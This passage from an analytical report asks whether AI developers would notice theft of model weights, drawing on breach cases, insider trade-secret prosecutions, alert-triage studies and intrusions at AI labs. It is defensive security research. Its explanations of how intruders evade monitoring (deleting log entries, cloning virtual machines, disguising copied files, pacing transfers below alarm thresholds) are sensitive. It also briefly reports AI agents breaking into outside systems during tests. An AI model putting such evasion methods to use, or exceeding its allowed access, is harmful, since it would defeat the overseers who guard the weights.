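In a September 2023 post, Microsoft wrote that the intruders had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its system fails. It later told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it corrected the post in March 2024. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the intruders had taken other keys. The start date of the email theft is uncertain too, because the standard 30-day log retention may have hidden activity before 15 May.

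A developer trying to explain a suspected theft of weights could face the same problem, with a list of plausible routes and no record that could confirm or rule out any of them. A terabyte of weights is much harder to move unseen than a signing key, which takes up at most a few kilobytes. But the key could be used only against Microsoft's servers, where a customer might see the result, whereas a thief can run stolen weights on machines that the developer will never see.

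### F5

F5 sells equipment and software that direct and protect the network traffic of large organisations. The company disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US financial regulator, that it had learned on 9 August 2025 of a break-in by a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor". The intruders had long-term access to systems including the development environment for BIG-IP, F5's main product line. They took parts of the source code, information about security flaws that F5 was still fixing, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

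F5 did not specify when the intrusion began, as The Stack noted, or say in its filing who noticed it or how. A Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2025) put the start in late 2023, citing unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. They said that the intruders entered through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, then moved to F5's virtual machines and stayed almost inactive for more than a year. One of them called this long inactivity a common tactic against companies that delete their logs after about a year because they are expensive to keep.

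If F5 kept logs for a year, its records in August 2025 would have gone back only to August 2024, at least eight months after the reported entry. The company could still establish that the intruders had taken some files. Its statements that it had "no evidence" of access to other systems are harder to judge without knowing what records it had for the first months. F5 did have outside firms check its conclusion that nobody had altered its source code.

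On the day of the disclosure, F5 also published a flaw in BIG-IP that it believed could only disrupt service. In March 2026 it reclassified the flaw as one that lets an attacker run code on the machine, and the US government warned that attackers were exploiting it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). Neither F5 nor the government has publicly connected those attacks to the stolen files, but a company that knows a file was stolen can still misjudge what it contained.

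### How the victims found out

The cases can be sorted by who or what first exposed the intruder. The table counts each victim separately because the SolarWinds and Microsoft cases affected several organisations, which did not all find out in the same way.

| Route of discovery | Victims | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own monitoring or staff | Nortel | An internal investigator found the breach |
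| | FireEye | An alert about a second phone, followed by a question to the employee |
| | US State Department | A custom rule on a log that cost extra |
| Outside notification | NXP | A tip from Transavia after Fox-IT's investigation |
| | SolarWinds | Contact from FireEye |
| | Microsoft | A call from the State Department |
| | US Commerce Department | Notice from Microsoft on 23 June 2023 |
| Attacker error | None on its own | The link between Transavia and NXP helped investigators |
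| Chance | None on its own | Chimera happened to attack a second Dutch company that then hired Fox-IT |
| Not disclosed | F5 | The company stated only that it had "learned" of the intrusion |

Whether an intruder made a mistake is partly a matter of judgement. Chimera's link between two victims looks like an error because it exposed the larger theft, but an intruder may accept that risk for the convenience of working from a network it already controls. The phone that exposed the intruders at FireEye is harder to call a mistake, because they needed some way past two-factor authentication.

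Intruders used what they gained from breaching SolarWinds and Microsoft to get into customers' systems, and both companies learned of it from a customer. The customers noticed because the intruders had come for their data. A thief who copies a developer's weights takes nothing from its customers, so they would have no reason to notice. A developer would more plausibly find out as NXP did, when someone investigating a different victim, such as a security firm or a government agency, finds traffic that leads back to the developer's network. That requires the thief to reuse equipment or connections, and someone to be investigating the other victim.

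The alerts that exposed the intrusions at FireEye and the State Department looked like ordinary events, but both organisations investigated them. A frontier developer might not have investigated the same alerts, especially if its researchers often registered new devices or opened unusual files.

### Whether such thefts always come to light

The five cases show that thefts of technical secrets have gone undetected for long periods at capable companies, including Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies in the world, and F5, which sells security products. A developer therefore cannot be certain it would notice a theft just because it employs good engineers.

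We can't estimate from these five cases how often state intrusions stay hidden for months or years. The cases are famous partly because the discovery was late or the victim important, and there is no count of comparable companies that caught a state intruder in the first week or never caught one. Averaging how long the five intrusions stayed hidden would therefore be meaningless. The public also learns of intrusions later than the victims do. Nortel found its intruders about eight years before the public read about them, and the details of the NXP case became public almost four years after NXP learned them. F5 disclosed its intrusion 67 days after finding it, and during that time the US Justice Department determined that a delay was warranted. A developer could therefore have already found a theft of its weights, even though none has been publicly confirmed.

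Somebody eventually found the intruders in all five cases, but a list of known thefts, like Mandiant's statistics, leaves out the undiscovered ones.

There is a better version of the objection. State intruders tend to stay for a long time, because they want next month's secrets as well as this month's, and each additional month gives the victim another chance to notice them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a fixed probability h of noticing an intruder in any given month. The chance that the intruder is still undetected after t months is

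(1 − h)^t

If the monthly chance of detection, h, is 5%, an intruder has a 95% chance of going unnoticed for one month, 74% for six months, 29% for two years and 5% for five years. A company with this detection rate would find nearly every intruder who stayed for five years, but it would miss 19 out of 20 thieves who copied one model and were gone within a month, if they left no trace that someone could find later. Its record of eventually catching long-term intruders would therefore be a poor guide to its chance of catching a single quick theft.

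Assuming a constant h is unrealistic. Moving a large file is more conspicuous than sitting quietly, so discovery could be much more likely in the month of the copying than in other months. F5's intruders reportedly waited for more than a year, which would have lowered their monthly risk. A state that wanted every new model would also have to return for each one, as Chimera returned to NXP for new chip designs, and would risk discovery each time.

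Discovery also has to come soon enough to be useful. Nortel's intruders had about four years to read its research before the company found them. A thief who went undetected for that long could use a stolen model for most of the period in which it was valuable.

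## Why monitoring that was in place missed intruders

FireEye and the US State Department caught their intruders because their systems recorded an odd event accurately and someone followed it up. Monitoring can fail at any of these steps. The record may be missing when someone needs it, it may be false because the intruder controls the machine that produced it, or it may set off an alarm that nobody acts on. Government advisories and post-mortems document missing records and ignored alarms well, but there is much less public evidence about falsified records.

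### Missing records

Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to the Chinese state, is the best-documented hacking group that lives off the land. It broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory from CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies abroad. The US agencies found indications that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

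Volt Typhoon typically got in through a flaw in an internet-facing network device. It then used real administrator accounts and built-in Windows tools, and rarely installed malicious software. In the victim's logs, most of its work would look like an administrator logging in and running standard commands. The group also collected login records, apparently to learn users' habits, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that it wouldn't trigger an alarm.

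The victims may have had log entries for many of these actions, but no record of normal behaviour detailed enough to show which entries were abnormal. A frontier developer would have the same difficulty, because its researchers routinely open checkpoints and move very large files. A terabyte transfer would be easier to notice at a water company, which has no ordinary reason to send that much data.

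The five-year figure doesn't transfer directly to weight theft. The US agencies believe that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis rather than spying. They also believe that once it had working accounts, it did little except renew them. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. Some victims were also small organisations with limited security.

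Volt Typhoon also deleted selected log entries. An empty log is a warning sign, but a log missing a few entries looks complete unless someone can compare it with another copy. CISA therefore advises organisations to store their logs in a central system. The intruder then has to get into that system too, which is easy if the same administrator accounts control both. Cryptography can reveal later deletions, but it can't recover an event that no system recorded.

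Some machines record very little, and the Brickstorm intrusions, which lasted 393 days on average, depended on them. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the campaign to suspected Chinese groups, whose victims included law firms, software providers and technology companies. The intruders hid their program on appliances, which are special-purpose devices such as firewalls and the servers that manage virtual machines. Many appliances can't run ordinary monitoring software and are missing from security teams' inventories and central logs. They also have little storage, so even a forensic team may find few traces of an intruder (Mandiant, 2026).

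Monitoring on the other machines did not make up for this. In at least two cases the intruders used the virtual machine manager to clone a server that held credentials, then took files from the clone without switching it on. The original server probably had security software, but the clone's copy of that software never ran because the clone was off. The only record of the cloning was in the manager's log. If a developer kept weights on a virtual disk, a thief could copy them the same way without appearing in the log of who opened the weight file.

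Useful records, where they existed, had often expired before Yoder and colleagues could investigate. In several cases the intruders had also removed their program, and investigators found it only in old backups. The intruders installed one copy after the victim began investigating, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later. So a clean scan on any one day would have been weak evidence that the intruders were gone.

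If a company keeps its logs for R days and finds an intruder after D days, the logs cover R / D of the intrusion, up to 100%:

| Logs kept for | Share of a 393-day intrusion covered | Share of a five-year intrusion covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 23% | 5% |
| One year | 93% | 20% |
| Three years | 100% | 60% |

A log kept for a fixed period is always missing the beginning of a longer intrusion. If a thief copied the weights in the first month of a 393-day intrusion, a one-year log would probably not show the theft, even though it covers 93% of that time.

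Storage costs alone don't justify short retention of simple event logs at a frontier developer. Ten million log entries a day at 1,000 bytes each come to about 18 terabytes over five years, no more than a modest number of checkpoints take up. But recording all the traffic on a connection that averages one gigabit per second would take 10.8 terabytes a day, so most organisations can keep only summaries of network traffic, such as which machines exchanged how much data and when.

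Such summaries would still have helped against Brickstorm. Appliances should rarely contact the public internet from their management addresses except to download updates or send crash reports, so other connections stand out. Yoder and colleagues also know of several organisations that found Brickstorm by scanning their backups. In these cases the evidence existed, but in places that security teams did not normally watch.

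### Records from a machine the intruder controls

A monitoring program on a server gets its information from the operating system, which relies on firmware, the software built into components such as the main board and the network card. Someone who controls a lower layer can change what the layers above receive, and the monitoring program has no independent way to check. For example, a network card has its own processor and firmware, so a tampered card could in principle send out more data than the operating system gave it. The operating system's traffic count would not include the extra data.

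Servers in large data centres usually also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board that often has its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart, repair or reinstall a server remotely, even when the operating system is off. BMC firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the system's resources, according to the *July 2 Advisory* (2025) from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines.

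Researchers have repeatedly found ways into BMCs. The firmware security firm Eclypsium published flaws in MegaRAC, BMC software from the US company AMI, in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The flaws included default passwords and ways to bypass the login check. This research shows what a capable attacker could do, but not that anyone has done it.

Evidence of real attacks is scarcer. In June 2025 CISA (2025) added the most recent of these flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or the victims. Earlier, in December 2021, the Iranian antivirus company Amnpardaz reported an implant, meaning hidden code that gives an intruder lasting access, in the BMC firmware of Hewlett Packard servers. The implant blocked firmware updates while showing them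 as successful, so an administrator who tried to replace the infected version would have believed that it was gone.

None of this evidence concerns an AI developer. The older flaws' absence from CISA's catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody used them, because victims have few ways to record attacks at this level.

According to Eclypsium, the flawed software runs on servers from several large manufacturers, including Supermicro and Gigabyte. Both companies sell servers for AI chips. An AI cluster may contain thousands of nearly identical machines, so one flaw could give an intruder access to many of them. The uniformity also helps the defender, because a server whose firmware or traffic differs from the rest is easier to spot. An intruder who restarted a server to load altered software would also take it out of service for a while, and the system that distributes work across the cluster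 would probably record the interruption.

Measured boot, a check on the lower layers, starts when the server is switched on. Each piece of startup software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next piece before running it, and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

H is a function whose output nobody can force to a chosen value. The chip has no other way to change the value until the server restarts, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A tampered component can't erase its fingerprint, because the previous component sent that fingerprint to the chip before the tampered one ran.

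Attestation lets another computer check the result. That computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with its final value. The other computer verifies the signature and compares the value with the one it expects. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an answer the chip signed before the intrusion.

This system covers only the components in the chain. The BMC and the network card have their own firmware, which the main startup sequence may not measure. Nothing checks the first piece of code, so it has to be trustworthy. Authentic firmware with an undiscovered flaw will pass. The chip records which software started, not what happened to it afterwards. In one Brickstorm case the intruders altered a running web server entirely in memory, without a restart, and a check of the startup software would not have detected the change. Attestation also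 doesn't help against a thief who logs in to an untampered server with a stolen account.

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable to a separate recorder, so an intruder can't alter its count from the server. If the server's log shows 500 gigabytes sent in a day and the tap counted 600, either the log is wrong or something below the operating system is sending data.

The tap has to be on every route out, including the separate network that connects the BMCs. It usually can't read encrypted traffic, so it can show how much data went where but not whether the data were weights. If the thief sends them to a popular cloud service, as Chimera did with NXP's files, the destination may look normal. A thief who hides the weights in the model's answers to customers creates no discrepancy, because the answers appear in both records. The recorder also needs separate administrators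 and passwords, or the intruder could alter it too.

### Alarms that nobody acted on

In 2013 thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records from the US retailer Target. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses. The thieves entered the network on 12 November with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Around 28 November Target's antivirus software detected suspicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the thieves installed software there to move the card data out, and a separate detection system from FireEye raised an urgent alert. It raised more urgent alerts when they updated the software on 2 and 3 December.

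Target's security team did not respond to the FireEye alerts, and it had not allowed the FireEye system to delete suspicious software automatically. The stolen data began leaving Target's network on 2 December, two days after the first alert, and about 11 gigabytes went out over the next two weeks. Target officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. The account of the ignored alerts comes from a Bloomberg Businessweek article, and Target had not finished its own investigation when the Senate staff wrote their report. The staff thought the alerts' generic label, "malware.binary", might have looked like a false positive to a team that saw many of them.

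The 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, is better documented. The times below come from the *Capita plc and CPSL Monetary Penalty Notice*, issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Monitoring software raises a high-priority alert |
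| 22 March, about 08:50 | A further alert warns that the security team is missing its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder uses a stolen administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The security team isolates the device |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita declares a major incident |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder starts to deploy ransomware |

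The intruder took about 975 gigabytes, almost all of it from 30 March onwards. That is roughly the size of a model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each. The copying began eight hours after Capita had declared a major incident, so the company lost the data even though it knew it had an intruder.

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but in the five months up to the attack it did so for between 19% and 29%. It usually had one analyst per shift. Capita told the regulator that it had been handling an unusual number of alerts, and high-priority alerts had doubled that month. But its response rate had been even lower in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. Capita also argued that its software had stopped the malicious file automatically. The regulator replied that the file had run long enough to install two more malicious programs.

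The ICO concluded that a response within four hours would probably have confined the attack on Capita to one device. In 2025 Capita admitted liability and agreed to pay £14 million, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

Even an hour may be too long against some criminals. Mandiant found that the median time between a first break-in and the handover of access to a second criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. That makes sense for any single alert, but doing it for all of them adds to the kind of workload that overwhelmed Capita's team.

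### How many alarms are false

A large organisation can have this problem even with accurate detection software. Suppose that a company records 10 million harmless events a day and its software wrongly flags 0.01% of them. The staff receive

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

If a real theft also adds one event, which the software flags 90% of the time, about 0.09% of that day's alarms would be real (0.9 / 1,000.9). An analyst would have to go through more than a thousand alarms to find the theft, and would have learned that alarms are nearly always false. Industry guidance that the ICO cites in the Capita case suggests three to five analysts per shift for about 200 alerts a day. At that ratio, 1,000 alerts a day would need 15 to 25 analysts per shift.

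A lower false-alarm rate helps, but it has to fall a long way:

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.00001% | 1 | 47% |

The table assumes that the software still catches 90% of thefts at every rate. In practice, a company that makes its software less sensitive to harmless events usually makes it less sensitive to thefts too.

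Combining alarms often works better. If the 10 million events come from 10,000 accounts with 1,000 events each, an account produces an average of 0.1 false alarms a day. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a given account produces three or more in one day is about 0.016%. Only one or two accounts a day would do so by accident, and the security team could investigate them all. At Target, two products had flagged the same server within days, so a rule that combined alarms might have singled it out.

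The independence assumption is optimistic. Some accounts constantly set off false alarms because their owners do unusual work, as AI researchers often do. A thief who triggers only one alarm on each of several accounts would stay below the threshold.

### Whether AI reduces missed alarms

Companies can receive 3,000 or more security alerts a day, and staff at many companies leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, according to *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. If a company's software raised an alert for 90% of thefts and its staff investigated a random half of all alerts, they would investigate the alerts for only 45% of thefts.

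Several companies now sell AI systems that sort alerts before a human sees them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested one made by Microsoft, his employer. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, and the third got the emails in the AI's order of priority but didn't know AI was involved. The AI had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with false ones to see how the analysts would react to mistakes.

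In the product's normal setup, analysts review only the emails that the AI flags as malicious, and the AI closes the rest. Bono calculated the results for this setup from the analysts' answers. With a faultless AI, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI, and they caught 88% of the malicious emails instead of 79%.

If the AI catches only 80% of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and analysts confirm 88% of those they see, the overall share caught is 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%. Analysts who read everything caught 79%. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the AI improved detection either. The AI would have to catch about 90% of malicious emails to match analysts who read everything.

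Few security teams can read every alert, however. If analysts without AI catch 79% of the real threats among the alerts they read but read only half, they catch about 40% overall, well below the 70% with AI triage. AI triage may therefore reduce missed threats at an overloaded company but increase them at one whose staff already investigate every alert carefully.

The trial gives less guidance on detecting weight theft. About 12% of the original emails were malicious, whereas fewer than one in a thousand alarms in the example above is real. An AI can also learn to spot phishing from many similar past emails, but no developer has a collection of confirmed weight thefts. Another experiment, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), compared analysts with and without an AI investigator in simulated scenarios. It randomly assigned 148 analysts, according to Dropzone AI, which makes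 the investigator and paid for the study. Neither trial tested whether analysts would notice a real intruder among a company's everyday alerts.

Bono also found that when the AI wrongly labelled a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw the label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. A company should therefore hide the AI's verdict from anyone rechecking alerts that the AI has closed.

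If staff recheck a random 5% of the closed alerts in this way and miss 17% of the real threats among them, their chance of catching any one wrongly closed alert is 0.05 × 0.83, or about 4%. They would almost always miss a theft that triggered only one such alert, but if a slow theft triggered one every day for 30 days, they would have about a 72% chance of catching at least one.

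## Court records of employees who copied AI secrets

An analyst who investigates an alert usually starts by checking whether the person using an account is its owner. An employee who steals files passes this check, because they log in with their own password, often from a company laptop, and open files that their job requires. The log shows only actions that the employer allows, and it doesn't record the employee's purpose. The pattern may still look wrong, for example if someone copies a year's worth of documents in an afternoon.

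Court documents describe such cases in more detail than companies usually publish. But prosecutors and plaintiffs write these documents to prove wrongdoing, so they mention only in passing how the company noticed the copying. None of the four cases below involves a confirmed theft of model weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trade secrets among them described Google's own AI chips, its systems for chips bought from another company, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

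Google's data-loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network. Ding copied text from the original files into the Notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A check that recognises a confidential file by its name or fingerprint would not have matched the new PDFs. In 2024 prosecutors alleged that this method evaded Google's data-loss prevention, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The 2025 indictment alleges only that it helped him evade "immediate detection".

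On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this within six days, though prosecutors don't explain how. Ding told a Google investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads.

Google discovered those uploads only after it learned, on about 29 December, that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found them, 587 days after the first one. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

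The records had therefore survived for 19 months, unlike the logs in many of the state intrusions. Google could have found the first uploads when it questioned Ding on 8 December if it had searched that far back. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after he had signed the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

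Google also compared the times and places of badge scans with the internet addresses of logins. If someone's badge was scanned in California while they logged in from elsewhere, the system would alert the security team. A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. Google discovered this from camera footage at the end of the month, and prosecutors don't mention whether the scans had triggered an alert.

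On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The verdict establishes that Ding stole the secrets, but prosecutors did not have to prove how Google found out, so that part of the account has been tested less thoroughly.

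### An xAI engineer and three chip engineers

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had helped build its chatbot, Grok. Li allegedly copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of its security software's logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

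xAI also alleged that Li had deleted his browser history and system logs and had renamed and compressed files, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. If so, the deletions missed at least one record, perhaps because the security software stored its logs somewhere Li couldn't reach.

After xAI discovered the copying, it still did not know where all the copies were. The company claims that Li confessed in writing and handed over devices, but that he had changed the password to an account containing some of the files and had not disclosed other accounts. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI alleged in a later filing that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal accounts.

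That filing belonged to a separate suit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging its employees to steal. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She ruled that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. Her rulings did not decide the claims against Li.

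In a case about processors, prosecutors charged three engineers in February 2026 with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that one of them, Samaneh Ghandali, sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information outside Google. Ding signed a similar statement four months later.

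Prosecutors allege that the group then changed its method, and that over several months Ghandali and her husband photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential documents, including about 24 on his work computer the night before they flew to Iran. Because no file left his computer, his employer's logs would show only that he had opened documents on it. If the allegations are true, catching one method of copying led the thieves to switch to another that network monitoring couldn't detect.

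### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, and a judge set his trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

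A physical search exposed the device. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* describes the search as a security sweep, while Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times, describes it as a routine check. OpenAI then used its own AI models to analyse the device and trace it to an employee. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the room had no camera when the device was placed there, but other cameras had recorded Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI added a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October.

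The recording may have gone unnoticed for longer than the two days between installation and discovery. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. If they are right, either an earlier recorder escaped notice for weeks or OpenAI's installation date is wrong.

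Alfozan had also allegedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi organisations. Those questions would have left a record on OpenAI's systems, but according to published accounts, the search of the room exposed him.

Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer, and he isn't charged with espionage. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor nevertheless told the court that he had trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer can have such material for legitimate reasons, so finding it doesn't establish theft, whether prosecutors find it or a company's monitoring does.

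OpenAI said in October that it had so far seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times. The company didn't specify in the statement which records it had checked or how far back they went. It made the statement early in the investigation, before prosecutors described the recordings on his computer.

### What the monitoring measures

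| Copying | Start | Discovery | Gap | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's first uploads | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 587 days | News of his start-up, then a search of old logs |
| Ding's later uploads | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Six days or less | Not disclosed |
| Li's alleged copying | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 17 days | Routine review of security logs |
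| The OpenAI recorder | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | About two days | Physical search |

The table omits Ghandali because prosecutors did not announce when her transfers began.

Data-loss prevention software examines each transfer. It can check whether a file contains certain words or number patterns, whether it matches a known confidential document, and whether it is going to a forbidden destination. Behavioural monitoring examines the person instead, and compares today's activity with that person's habits or with colleagues in similar jobs. A simple version calculates

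score = (today's activity − usual activity) ÷ usual day-to-day variation

Suppose an engineer opens 60 documents on an average day, with a typical variation of 20, and a monitoring system scores each day by how many typical variations it is above the average. A day with 260 documents would score 10 and probably trigger an alarm. Ding's 1,000 files, if spread evenly over the 346 days of his first uploads, come to about three a day, which would add only 0.15 to the score. An employee who copies everything on one day, as Li allegedly did, would stand out far more.

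Prosecutors described Google's system without giving its detection rate or false-alarm rate. The four cases show that monitoring sometimes catches an employee, but not how many others it missed or how many innocent people it flagged.

Monitoring can be more sensitive when fewer people are under observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring rule wrongly flags 1% of employees each month. A company that monitored 5,000 employees would have to investigate 50 innocent people a month. If only 50 employees could reach the weights and the company monitored only them, the same rule would flag one innocent person every two months. The company could make the rule ten times as likely to flag an innocent person and still have only five such cases a month. But it would then investigate each of the 50 more than once a year on average, and it would be hard to keep researchers under that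 much suspicion.

### Whether the cases transfer to weights

The size of the weights rules out some of these methods. Ding stole more than 2,000 pages, or about 200 megabytes at a generous 100 kilobytes per page. Under RAND's cautious assumption, a one-terabyte model would compress to 100 gigabytes, which is still 500 times as much. Photographing that much data from a screen would take 20 million photographs, assuming 10,000 characters per screen and two characters per byte. At one photograph every five seconds, that would take more than three years without a break.

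Spreading the transfer out is more plausible. A thief who copied 100 gigabytes over 346 days, the period of Ding's first uploads, would move about 290 megabytes a day, no more than a short video. A rule that checks only daily totals might miss this, but one that adds up transfers to personal accounts over several months should not. Ding's slow pace worked partly because his total was also small.

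The number of people with access to the weights is less certain than the weights' size. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's main code store could see details of projects unrelated to their own work, as The Indian Express reported. OpenAI replied that the store doesn't contain model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. If so, far fewer people would be able to steal weights than could have copied documents as Ding did. But RAND's warning about untracked copies applies here too, because the official access list doesn't cover a checkpoint that a researcher has moved to another server.

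Theft is also harder to detect by data volume among the small group of people with access to the weights, because moving very large files is part of their work. The developer would need to check whether a copy went somewhere it shouldn't, using access logs for the weight files and records of every destination.

Ding and Li also drew attention in ways that a weight thief could avoid. Ding pitched a start-up to investors, and Li resigned days after the alleged copying. An employee working for an intelligence service could stay in the job and let others use the weights commercially. xAI's routine review detected the alleged copying within 17 days, but that was long enough for Li to make further copies.

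## Intrusions and unnoticed activity at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders lack the legitimate access that an employee such as Li starts with, but they have broken into both OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. In 2026 the two companies also disclosed that their own AI agents, models that operate software autonomously, had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Neither company has reported losing weights in any of these events, but the dates show how quickly each company noticed unauthorised activity.

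### Break-ins from outside

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have discussed GPT-4 in those channels. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, gave some board members a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company. The public heard of the break-in only in 2024. Reuters doesn't explain how OpenAI noticed the hacker or how long the hacker had been inside.

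Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's code in July 2026 through the ChatGPT accounts of several employees, with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. Its reply to Reuters doesn't mention an alert from its own systems. If OpenAI had caught the researchers itself, it would have had a reason to announce it, but it might also prefer not to reveal what its monitoring can detect.

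Anthropic has disclosed more about its response to Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into the company's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). They then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and Cathedral's AI agents found ways in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia.

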